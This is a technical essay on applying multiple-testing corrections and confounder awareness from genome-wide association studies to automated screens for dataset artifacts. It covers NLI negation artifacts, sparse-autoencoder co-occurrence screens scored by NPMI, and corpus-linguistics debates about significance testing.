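# Multiple testing and confounding in automated searches for dataset artifacts

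## Genome-wide scans and screens of training data

A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how people made a dataset rather than from the task or subject it is meant to represent. A model trained on the data can learn the pattern. Automated tools now search for artifacts by scoring pairs of features, where a feature is any property that a document has or lacks, such as a word, a format or a topic. The tools report the pairs with the strongest association, which occur together much more or much less often than unrelated features would. In a search over millions or billions of pairs, some associations will look strong by chance, and others will be real but reflect only the mix of sources the documents came from. Geneticists faced both problems about two decades ago, when they began to scan whole genomes for variants linked to disease, and the methods they developed to handle them are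 a natural starting point for screening text.

### Negation and contradiction

A standard example of an artifact comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, means that another, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). For two large English NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers were shown a premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs that the workers took shortcuts. For example, one hypothesis contradicts a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by saying that she does not take money for them. Enough workers used negation in this way that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Román Jaimes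 (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, reports that the words "nobody is" occur 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always with the label contradiction.

Nobody can do the task as intended without the premise, but a simple text classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on the hypotheses alone chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Models that see the premise may use the same clues. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI and sorted the test examples into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The model's accuracy was 82.5% overall and 65.7% in its worst group.

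*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task. The link between negation and contradiction may fit this definition only in part. Contradictions between sentences that people write for other reasons may well contain more negations than entailments do, in which case only the excess in the dataset is an artifact. Counting words in the dataset cannot measure that excess, because nobody has the ideal sample to compare it with, and collecting one is usually far too expensive.

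The main argument for searching without a list of suspected artifacts is that such a list contains only what its author has thought of. A careful person might have guessed in advance that negation would be an artifact in SNLI, but would have been less likely to guess "a cat", which occurs 1,718 times in Román Jaimes's count, 85% of them in contradictions. The likely reason is that SNLI's premises are photo captions, many of the photos show dogs, and a worker who wants to contradict a caption about a dog writes about a cat. Gururangan and colleagues also noticed that SNLI's annotation guidelines illustrated entailment with a sentence about animals outdoors, and that "animal" and "outdoors" were then among the words most typical of entailment. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found previously unreported artifacts in two public datasets, including punctuation in a hate speech dataset and the form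 of the question in a dataset of yes/no questions.

### The 2×2 table

Most such searches begin by taking two properties that each example has or lacks and counting the four combinations. The counts below are for the 206,175 MultiNLI training examples that Sagawa and colleagues used. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) gives the counts for each label; here, entailment and neutral are combined in one row.

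| | Negation word | No negation word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 | 68,656 |
| Entailment or neutral | 3,513 | 134,006 | 137,519 |
| Total | 14,671 | 191,504 | 206,175 |

Two properties are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probability of the other. Contradictions make up 33.3% of all examples, so if being a contradiction were independent of containing a negation word, about 4,885 of the 14,671 examples with a negation word would be contradictions. The actual number is 11,158.

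The null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test is meant to reject, is here that the two properties are independent. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as far from expectation as the observed data. The usual test for this table is the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It gives a p-value with more than 2,800 zeros after the decimal point, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

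The two columns show how strong the association is, which the p-value does not measure. Of the examples with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. Geneticists usually prefer the odds ratio, the odds of contradiction with the word divided by the odds without it, which here is about 7.4. A strong association can also cover only a small part of the data. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that in SNLI a negation raises the chance of contradiction from 33.3% to 58.4%, but only 3.3% of contradictions contain one.

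A tiny p-value also does not show what caused an association. Suppose one prolific annotator often uses the word "nobody" and never ends a sentence with a full stop. Across the dataset, "nobody" and the missing full stop will be associated, though neither affects the other. The annotator is a confounder, a third factor that influences two features and so makes them associated. In genetics, the classic confounder is ancestry. Groups of different descent can differ both in their genetic variants and in their rates of a disease, and geneticists call the resulting false associations population stratification.

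### Why geneticists gave up candidate genes

Geneticists also used to choose in advance what to test. Before they could cheaply read variants across the whole genome, those who studied depression picked candidate genes on biological grounds. Their favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that transports serotonin. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with one another, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*.

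Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, used data on 621,214 people to test the 18 candidate genes that had each featured in at least ten papers on depression. For 16 of these genes, most earlier studies had concentrated on a single variant. The team tested those 16 variants against up to eight measures of depression, with a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Only one variant passed, on one measure, and its effect was very small. With up to 128 tests, about 0.4 passes would be expected by chance, so one pass is weak evidence of a real association. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were. One of them, DRD2, was clearly associated with depression in one dataset, but the association did not replicate in the other.

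Border and colleagues found by simulation that their sample would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for the small candidate-gene studies to detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been decided by coin toss. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of candidate genes, that big studies miss real effects because they measure depression crudely.

Small samples partly explain why there were so many positive findings, and selective publication probably explains the rest. The strongest variant in the large depression scan of the time had an odds ratio of 1.044, and a study would need roughly 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of how candidate genes interact with environment, in which the median sample was 345. In the same review, 96% of novel findings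 were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

Findings from whole-genome scans do not all replicate either. When the team tested the 16 strongest results from the depression scan in a separate British sample, three passed. They had expected only two to seven to pass because the effects were so small. Small effects cannot explain why the candidate genes failed to replicate, since their reported effects were large. *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* (Fisher, 2025) describes a similar result for dyslexia. A scan of 51,800 people with a diagnosis and 1,087,070 without found 42 associated places in the genome, which included none of the common variants from the earlier small studies.

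### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests up to millions of variants, one by one, for association with a single trait. In the most common design, researchers recruit a large group of people with a disease (cases) and a comparable group without it (controls). A chip reads each person's DNA at several hundred thousand or more positions where people commonly differ by one letter. Software then uses reference genomes to infer the letters at many positions the chip skipped.

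For each variant, researchers can compute an odds ratio and a p-value from a 2×2 table of the variant's two versions against case or control status. In practice they mostly use a regression, which tests the same association while holding other variables constant. Border and colleagues, for example, adjusted for age, sex, testing centre, laboratory batch and ten measures of ancestry. Researchers keep the variants whose p-values fall below a strict threshold and test them again in people who were not in the first round.

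The customary significance threshold in genome-wide scans is 5×10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. If no variant had any effect, a million independent tests at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 would still give about 50,000 false findings. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, called the Bonferroni correction, holds the family-wise error rate (the probability of even one false finding in the whole study) to at most 5%.

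Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace the figure of one million tests to an early proposal that assumed 100,000 genes, with five variants tested in each and a separate test for each version of a variant. Those assumptions are long obsolete, but the figure remained in use because later estimates, made in quite different ways, were close to it.

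These estimates must account for correlation between variants. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so someone who carries one variant will often carry its neighbour. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. Because of it, tests on ten neighbouring variants may amount to little more than one test, and a Bonferroni correction that counts all ten is too severe, as Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008) point out in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*. For example, 7,519,176 variants came down to 431,896 independent tests in *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth*. Linkage disequilibrium also makes it harder to locate the source of an association, since a significant variant marks a stretch of the genome and may owe its association to a neighbour.

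Dudbridge and Gusnanto measured the effective number of tests directly. They randomly labelled half of about 3,000 British people from two control groups as "cases" and ran the whole scan, so any association was due to chance. They repeated this 10,000 times, recorded the smallest p-value in each run, and found the threshold that only 5% of these values fell below. Extrapolating from the variants on their chip to all the variants in the genome gave a threshold of 7.2×10⁻⁸, equivalent to about 693,000 independent tests. A quicker method, based on the correlations between variants, gave a number of tests about seven times too low for the variants on the chip (33,279, compared with 227,838 from random labelling). Using it would have let through too many false findings.

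They also gave a reason for strictness that has nothing to do with how many tests a particular team happens to run. Suppose someone picks one variant at random, tests it alone, and gets a p-value just under 0.05. No correction for multiple tests is due, and yet it would be absurd to announce a discovery, because there was almost no reason to expect one. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (power / threshold),

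where power is the probability that the test detects a real effect. With power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds by 16. That is plenty for a hypothesis that was already about as likely as not. For a variant with one chance in 100,000 of mattering, it leaves the odds at about 6,000 to 1 against. At a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ the multiplier is 16 million, and the same variant ends up at 160 to 1 in favour. Researchers who chose candidate genes behaved as if they were in the first situation, and the replication record suggests that they were much nearer the second.

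### From genomes to documents

The parts of a GWAS have rough counterparts in a search through training data.

| Genetics | Training data | Example from NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Feature | The hypothesis contains "nobody" |
| Person | Document | One premise with its hypothesis |
| Trait | Label | Contradiction |
| Ancestry | Source | The annotator who wrote the hypothesis |
| Linked neighbouring variants | Correlated features | "nobody" and "nobody is" |

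The third row holds only for data with labels. Most of the text that goes into a language model has none, so an unsupervised screen tests every feature against every other. A GWAS with 100,000 variants involves 100,000 tests, but a screen with 100,000 features involves just under five billion, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 5×10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻¹¹. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many rarely active units, can easily produce 100,000 features. The GWAS threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ does not apply to these screens because it depends on the length of the human genome and on how its variants correlate in a given population. One alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of trying to avoid every false finding.

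The missing trait also makes the results harder to interpret. A geneticist who finds a variant associated with diabetes already knows why the association matters. A screen that pairs "guitar" with "concert" has found a real association that is not an artifact, but its 2×2 table may look just like the one for the artifact linking negation with contradiction.

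## How a co-occurrence screen of text works

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a co-occurrence screen for unlabeled text. The screen takes its features from a language model's internal activity, so nobody has to decide in advance which words or topics to count.

### From documents to latents

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which carry information about that token and the text before it. A single one of these numbers is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts the activations into an even longer list, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

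a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x stands for the activations at one token, a for the longer list and x̂ for the reconstruction. The simple function σ sets many values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the numbers in a at zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways of doing this. One adds a penalty that grows with the size of the numbers in a, and the other keeps only the few largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

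A latent is one position in the list a. A large body of text covers many concepts but a single sentence involves only a few, so a network that must describe each token with a handful of latents tends to give each latent one meaning. Peng and colleagues show a latent that responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. To describe a latent, researchers usually give a language model some phrases that activate the latent and some that don't (ten of each, in the method Jiang and colleagues follow) and ask what the first group has in common.

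Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using text from chatbot conversations. Of its 65,536 latents, 61,521 came with descriptions. The rest may be latents for harmful content, since Goodfire had removed many of those, so the screen may miss patterns involving such content.

The team uses Llama only to process documents, which can come from any source. They run each document through the model and record each latent's highest activation on any token (max-pooling). They then convert that number to 1 if the latent was active and 0 if not. The result is a table with one row per document and one column per latent, which has about 308 million cells for 5,000 documents.

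This step discards how often and where each latent fires in a document. A latent that fires on one word counts as much as one that fires throughout, and two latents count as co-occurring even if they fire a thousand words apart. Longer documents also give every latent more chances to fire, so differences in length alone can make unrelated latents look associated.

SAEs have a mixed record as detectors. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on latents did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. They argue that such tests start from an already chosen concept, whereas an SAE's strength is listing concepts nobody thought to ask about. Their argument is a reasonable case for using latents to propose pairs, provided a more accurate method then checks them.

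### Scoring 1.89 billion pairs

With 61,521 latents there are 61,521 × 61,520 / 2 pairs, or about 1.89 billion. The score for each pair needs only three proportions: the share of documents with latent i, the share with latent j, and the share with both. Jiang and colleagues combine them into normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i,j))

The numerator is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of the two features' observed co-occurrence rate to the rate expected if they were independent. The denominator is the largest value PMI could take for a pair that co-occurs this often. The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that only occur together, and it approaches −1 for features that never co-occur.

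If two features each occur in only one of 5,000 documents, and it is the same document, all three proportions are 1/5,000. The numerator and denominator then both equal ln 5,000, so the pair gets the maximum score of 1. But a single shared document is almost no evidence that the features are related. If 5,000 latents each fired in one random document, about 2,500 of the roughly 12.5 million pairs would score 1 by chance.

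The association between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI, which is beyond any doubt statistically, gets a much lower score.

| Pair | NPMI | Probability of at least this much overlap if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word and contradiction in MultiNLI | 0.28 | below 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰ |
| Two features in 5 of 5,000 documents each, sharing one | 0.62 | about 0.005 |
| Two features in 1 of 5,000 documents each, sharing it | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

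The first probability is exact, so it differs from the chi-squared test's approximate p-value. For comparison, a Bonferroni correction for 1.89 billion tests would require a p-value below about 2.6×10⁻¹¹. NPMI measures the strength of an association without accounting for the amount of evidence for it. Damani and Ghonge (2013) criticize PMI for the same reason in *Appropriately Incorporating Statistical Significance in PMI*, writing that it "ignores the absolute amount of evidence".

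Negation also scores low because NPMI reaches 1 only if both features occur in exactly the same documents, and most contradictions contain no negation word. Even if every example with a negation word had been a contradiction, the score would have been only 0.42. A rare feature that perfectly predicts a common one can therefore score well below a threshold like 0.6, even though a model could easily exploit it.

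Jiang and colleagues also considered conditional occurrence, a score that would have caught this case. It is the larger of two probabilities, that of i given j and that of j given i, and it is 0.76 for negation and contradiction. But it ignores how common each feature is, so any feature paired with one found in 90% of documents will score about 0.9 even if the two are independent. When the team plotted both scores for a million pairs from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, more pairs had high conditional occurrence than high NPMI. That made it harder to choose a cut-off, and they chose NPMI.

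### Which pairs survive

Many of the highest-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet". To remove them, the team uses a model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then compares the lists to measure how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. They keep pairs with a high NPMI and a low similarity. In a test on 10,000 documents, they required an NPMI above 0.8 and a similarity below 0.2. For two samples of real data, they lowered the NPMI threshold to 0.6.

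Other filters remove more pairs. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post about the same work, mentions dropping very rare and very common latents because they can distort NPMI. This removes features that occur only once, but the filter can't be very strict if the screen is to find patterns that occur in only ten documents. The team also drops pairs whose latents fire mostly on the same token or on neighbouring ones, since these are often a single concept with two descriptions. A person then reviews the remaining pairs and the texts they came from.

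One filter uses a language model to remove latents whose descriptions it classifies as being about generic formatting, grammar or common words. This shortens the list a great deal, but it is risky in a search for artifacts, which are often of this kind. The filter would probably remove the punctuation artifact that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found in a hate speech dataset. Jiang and colleagues cite a case in which a latent that seemed to separate human from AI-written text fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

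None of these steps is a significance test. In the appendix where they justify their scores and comparisons, Jiang and colleagues report no p-values, do not estimate how many pairs would pass by chance, and do not correct for the number of pairs. They chose their thresholds to separate the unusual pairs from the rest, which is sensible for exploration but leaves the number of false findings unknown.

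### Planted correlations

To test whether the screen could find known patterns, the team had a language model write texts with odd combinations of features and mixed ten of them into 990 texts from the Pile. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, and some explained the rules of baseball in slang. Others gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone, which associated economics with both the tone and the politics. The screen recovered all the planted associations. In a larger test with 10,000 texts in total, it still found relevant pairs when the planted texts made up only 0.1% of the collection.

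The criterion for relevance was fairly loose. The academic tone counted as found if one description contained a word such as "economic", "political" or "business" and the other contained "academic" or "formal". Ordinary documents in the Pile might well produce such a pair. However, the share of flagged pairs that were relevant rose as the team planted more texts, which would be hard to explain if all the relevant pairs came from ordinary documents.

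The planted patterns were also the kind that NPMI scores highly. If two equally common latents share ten documents out of 10,000, each must occur in fewer than about 20 documents for their score to pass 0.8. Croatian and emojis are rare enough in the Pile for this to be possible. The tests therefore show that the screen can find rare features that occur almost exclusively together, but they give little evidence that it can find a widespread, looser association like the one between negation and contradiction.

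Results also depend on the SAE. The team repeated the test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. One with about 65,000 latents recovered some of the planted correlations, but with much more noise. Another with about 16,000 latents recovered none, probably because it often lacked the latents that the screen needed to pair. For example, none of its latent descriptions mentioned Croatian or Slavic.

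For comparison, the team gave the texts directly to a language model and asked it for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features. The collection of 10,000 texts was too long to process at once, so they split it into ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model named each planted correlation, by the share of texts that were planted.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
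|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

This comparison favours the screen. At 0.2%, a batch contains only about two planted texts, whereas the screen has all 20. The language model can also give only ten answers per batch, while the screen can return a list of any length, and a longer list is more likely to include the right pair. The test on 1,000 texts is fairer because both methods had the same texts. In that test, the language model's answers changed when the team shuffled the documents, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. This sensitivity to document order is a real weakness in a tool for auditing data.

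### Offensive comments and a second opinion

The team then ran the screen on 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments, a dataset used to study toxic language. Latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. According to the earlier post, the language model identified only the link between offensive language and religion in the same dataset.

Jiang and colleagues read these pairs as evidence of bias in the data. They may be right. As with negation and contradiction, though, even a representative sample might contain the same pattern, because people who write offensive comments often attack others for their race, gender or religion.

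Because latents are imperfect detectors, the team checked the flagged pairs using a second language model as a judge. They wrote new descriptions of both latents in each pair. The judge read 1,000 of the 5,000 texts and decided, from the descriptions alone, whether each feature was present, and the team recomputed NPMI from its answers. In both CivilComments and a sample of 5,000 texts from the Pile, the flagged pairs generally had higher recomputed scores than pairs from the language model or from a topic model, an older method that groups words into topics by how they co-occur. A hundred random pairs of latents mostly had low scores.

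This is good evidence that high-scoring latents often correspond to features that do co-occur in these texts. It does not rule out coincidence, because the judge is given some of the same documents that the screen used. If two unrelated features happen to share a document, even a perfect judge will find both there and confirm the pair. Similarly, the comparison with random pairs shows only that the selected pairs are stronger on average, which would be true even if many were coincidences.

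The judge also checked broader concepts, such as "offensive" and "religion", which a person had proposed after looking at the latents, and it confirmed most of the associations. Its instructions defined an offensive comment broadly, as one that is "offensive, questionable, toxic, inappropriate, or otherwise objectionable". It also judged all the concepts in one reply, so its answer on one could have influenced its answer on another.

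### Proposals from a language model, and word counts

Asking a language model for patterns has some advantages over a screen. The answers are readable sentences about concepts, so nobody has to work out what a badly described latent responds to. Some of the answers are also good. In the Pile, for example, both the language model and the screen found that discussions of software tend to be in question-and-answer form, a pattern that comes from the website StackExchange.

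Many of its proposals are true but useless, such as that medical research studies use specialized medical terminology (NPMI 0.94 according to the judge) or that discussions of economic policy criticize government spending or taxation (0.64). Others are plausible but wrong. For example, it proposed that comments criticizing media bias also discuss Russian interference in elections, but the judge found no comment that did both. It can also miss the strange patterns that matter most in an audit. None of its 100 proposals for the instruction data of the model Tulu-3 included the link that the screen found between maths prompts and a stock phrase in the answers.

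A much older approach is to count words and rank pairs of words by mutual information. A word is either in a document or not, so there are no descriptions to get wrong, and anyone can repeat the count and get the same result. But many features that matter are not words. No single word marks an academic tone, and a pattern involving Croatian would be spread over thousands of Croatian words, each rare. A latent can gather such cases into one column.

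Researchers who work with word pairs have, on the other hand, already tried to repair the score's blindness to evidence. Damani and Ghonge compare the actual number of co-occurrences with the expected number plus an allowance for chance:

score = ln[n(i,j) / (E + √(m × ln(1/δ) / 2))]

Here n(i,j) is the number of documents in which features i and j both occur, E is the number expected if the two were independent, and m is the number of documents with the more common feature. The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count is likely to differ from its expected value. The user chooses δ, an upper limit on the probability that chance alone will produce a count above E plus the allowance.

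With δ at 0.05, the pair of features that share their only document drops from a PMI of 8.5 to a score of −0.2. The pair of negation and contradiction falls only from 0.83 to 0.76, because the allowance is small relative to a count of 11,158. It now ranks above the first pair, as it should.

In tests with word counts from Wikipedia, this score beat plain PMI on all four of Damani and Ghonge's datasets. On 50 synonym questions, for example, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 62% for PMI and 54% for NPMI. These tests measure how closely a score matches human judgments of word meaning, so they do not show how many chance pairs it would let through in a search for artifacts. A δ of 0.05 is also suitable only for a single pair. In a search over 1.89 billion independent pairs, it could let through as many as 95 million by chance.

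## What rejecting the null hypothesis shows

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that two features are associated, even if the test accounts perfectly for chance. Whether the association is an artifact depends on its cause, and whether it matters depends on its strength and what the data is for. People easily confuse these claims because a tiny p-value seems to support all of them. In film reviews, for instance, the word "amazing" is associated with favourable ratings, and in a large enough collection the p-value will be tiny. But reviewers write "amazing" because they liked the film, so it would be odd to call the association a fault in the data.

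Large datasets make the confusion worse because even a weak association can be significant in them. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of documents, and occur together in 1.05% instead of the 1% expected if they were independent. In a sample of 5,000 documents, this difference would be far from significant. With about 1.4 million documents, the same slight excess passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1.89 billion pairs.

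### Kilgarriff's argument

Linguists argued about this problem two decades ago, when many of them were using significance tests to compare how often words occur in two collections of text (corpora). Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, claimed that such tests are rarely useful on large corpora. The argument has five steps:

1. The null hypothesis is that two phenomena are independent.
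2. People speak and write with purposes, so no two phenomena in language are exactly independent.
3. The null hypothesis is therefore always false, and a test that fails to reject it merely has too little data.
4. Modern corpora usually have enough data.
5. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore does not help linguists with the question they care about, which is whether there is a reason for the link or whether it is arbitrary.

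Kilgarriff illustrates the argument with supermarket purchases. People who buy cat food have no obvious reason to buy more or less shoe polish than others. But one of the two may sell slightly better in cold weather, on Saturday nights or in towns, and any such difference can make the null hypothesis false. A test on 1,000 shopping trips would detect the link between strawberries and cream but not the one between cat food and shoe polish, while a test on a billion trips would probably detect both.

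The second step is hard to prove but very plausible for text. Topic, genre, date and author all influence many features at once, and any shared influence is likely to leave at least a small association between them. The argument is weaker for rare features, as Kilgarriff accepts, because even a huge corpus may contain few examples of them.

To show the effect, Kilgarriff took the 820 texts of at least 20,000 words in the written part of the British National Corpus and randomly divided them into two corpora of 410 texts each. For each word, he then calculated an error term, one of the terms summed in the chi-squared test, with a small correction. If he had randomly assigned each occurrence of a word instead of whole texts, this term would have averaged 0.5.

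| Words, by frequency rank | Mean error term |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 18.76 |
| 41–80 | 10.71 |
| 321–640 | 5.30 |
| 2,561–5,120 | 5.82 |
| 10,241–20,480 | 3.07 |
| 40,961–81,920 | 1.15 |

The average error term was above 3.94 in every frequency band down to rank 10,240, although only about one word in 200 should have had an error term that high. A linguist who did not know how Kilgarriff had made the two corpora might have concluded that they contained different kinds of English.

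The cause is that words cluster within documents. A novel with a heroine called Matilda uses her name hundreds of times, and most other novels never use it. Even very common words cluster to some extent. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, by Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, compares "for" and "I", which are about equally frequent in the British National Corpus. The rate of "for" is similar in most texts, while "I" is very common in some and rare in many others. The chi-squared test treats every word as an independent observation, so it counts 400 uses of a name in one novel as 400 pieces of evidence. For the ten most common words, the error term was about 37 times what it should have been, so 37 occurrences provided roughly as much evidence as one independent observation.

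This experiment does not quite support the argument it accompanies. Kilgarriff assigned the texts at random, so there was no systematic difference between the two corpora. The hypothesis that they came from the same population was true, and the test rejected it only because the test also assumes that the words within a text are independent, which they are not. Kilgarriff's paper therefore describes two different problems. First, a test can exaggerate the evidence by counting the wrong units, which a better test can fix. Second, real but trivial associations become significant in large datasets, even with a perfect test.

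### Counting documents instead of words

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) deals with the first problem by treating each text as one observation. They calculate how often a word occurs in each text and compare the frequencies from one corpus with those from the other. One of their methods, the bootstrap test, repeatedly draws whole texts at random from each corpus, with replacement, and checks how often the difference between the corpora changes direction.

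In a collection of 409 British fiction texts, the name Matilda occurs 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women. The chi-squared test gives this difference a p-value below 0.0001. But only five of the texts contain the name, and one of them accounts for all 408 uses by men. The bootstrap test gives the same difference a p-value of 0.78.

The team also repeated Kilgarriff's experiment on a larger scale. They randomly divided 400 works of fiction into two groups 500 times and tested 3,302 words each time. When there is no real difference, a valid test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 10% below 0.1 and 1% below 0.01. The chi-squared test's p-values were clearly uneven for 57.6% of the words. For three tests that treated texts as the units, including the bootstrap, the figure was only 3.6% to 4.8%, and these were infrequent words concentrated in a few texts.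 When the team randomly assigned individual words to the groups instead of whole texts, the chi-squared test no longer gave p-values that were too small for any word, which is strong evidence that clustering was the cause.

Tests on whole texts still find many differences. The bootstrap test found 74 common words that men and women used at significantly different rates, including "she", which occurs about 7,900 times per million words in men's fiction and 19,600 times in women's. It did not confirm several differences that the chi-squared test had found, such as men's greater use of "up", "down", "out" and "back". Lijffijt and colleagues point out that someone could easily have mistaken these for a discovery about men's interest in space. They also note that about half of the women's fiction was written for female readers, so some of the remaining differences may come from the audience rather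 than the author's sex.

Jiang and colleagues' screen has one row per document, so repeated words cannot inflate its counts. But documents can also cluster. For example, a thousand pages from one website may share a template, in which case they are not independent observations, just as words from the same novel are not.

### Effect sizes and random samples

The linguist Stefan Gries replied to Kilgarriff in the same volume of the journal. According to Koplenig's (2019) *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, Gries argued that researchers should also report the effect size, a measure of how large a difference is, and that doing so removes many of the problems with significance tests. This advice is sensible and partly addresses the problem of trivial associations. Koplenig calculates that a difference between 50% and 50.5% becomes highly significant with about 600,000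 observations. (The paper prints the second figure as 50.05%, but a difference that small would take about 60 million.) Readers who saw both percentages would not mistake the p-value for a measure of importance.

Koplenig goes further and argues that corpus linguists should give up significance tests. These tests assume a random sample from a defined population, and nobody has ever drawn a random sample of English. Slightly more than 10% of the British National Corpus is speech, for example, although people may well produce far more speech than writing. Koplenig invented a small language in which two features were related differently in speech and writing, and drew samples of 300 sentences with every possible mix of speech and writing. The p-value was above 0.05 for about 53% of the mixes and below it for the rest, so the result depended on the mix, which corpus designers have no objective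 way to choose. Testing whole texts does not help, because such tests assume that the texts are a random sample.

Koplenig also disputes Kilgarriff's reasoning, arguing that a test requires researchers to choose the sample at random, not people to choose their words at random. This seems right, but it does not refute the point about trivial associations.

Koplenig's objection matters less for an audit of training data than for linguistics. A linguist studies a corpus to learn about a language, while an auditor often wants to know about the dataset itself and has all of it. In SNLI's training data, for example, "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, and an auditor can establish this without a significance test. A model trained on a dataset can, in principle, learn accidental associations as well as systematic ones. A test becomes useful when the auditor has screened only a sample or wants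 to know whether the process that produced the data would produce the same association again.

In *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* (2019), Koplenig proposes a permutation test for cases where there is no population to generalize to. The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who imagined writing the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen on cards, shuffling them and dealing them into two new groups. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by as much as the real ones, nationality and height are probably related. In a screen, one could repeatedly shuffle which documents have a feature and count how often it co-occurs with another feature at least as much as in the real data. The test doesn't assume random sampling, but it still treats documents as interchangeable, and with enough documents it will still detect trivial associations.

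### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) bring significance testing back to dataset artifacts, with a null hypothesis based on a view of language. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. They argue that understanding language is such a task because context can reverse the meaning of any word. "Amazing", for example, can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They therefore consider every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, meaning that a model should not rely on it.

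To model how such correlations get into a dataset, they imagine a person drawing examples from an unbiased source, where half of the examples containing a given word are positive and half are negative. Whenever an example contains the word and is negative, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. So for every positive example with the word that enters the dataset, only 1 − r negative ones do. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then

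p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share of positive examples settles at 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 with no bias (r = 0) and 1 if the person rejects every negative example (r = 1). If there is any bias, collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 0.5. Gardner and colleagues do not suggest that annotators work this way, only that the result resembles the effect of many human biases.

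To detect the bias, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p̂ is the observed share of examples with the label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of times the word occurs. The z-statistic measures how many standard errors separate the two shares, and a value above about 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance even among tens of thousands of words. With two equally common labels, the typical value of z is √n × r/(2 − r).

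Suppose r is 0.1, so the person rejects one in ten of the negative examples that contain the word. The share of positive examples is then 52.6%. With this same bias, the z-statistic will be about 0.5 if the word occurs 100 times, 5.3 if it occurs 10,000 times and 53 if it occurs a million times.

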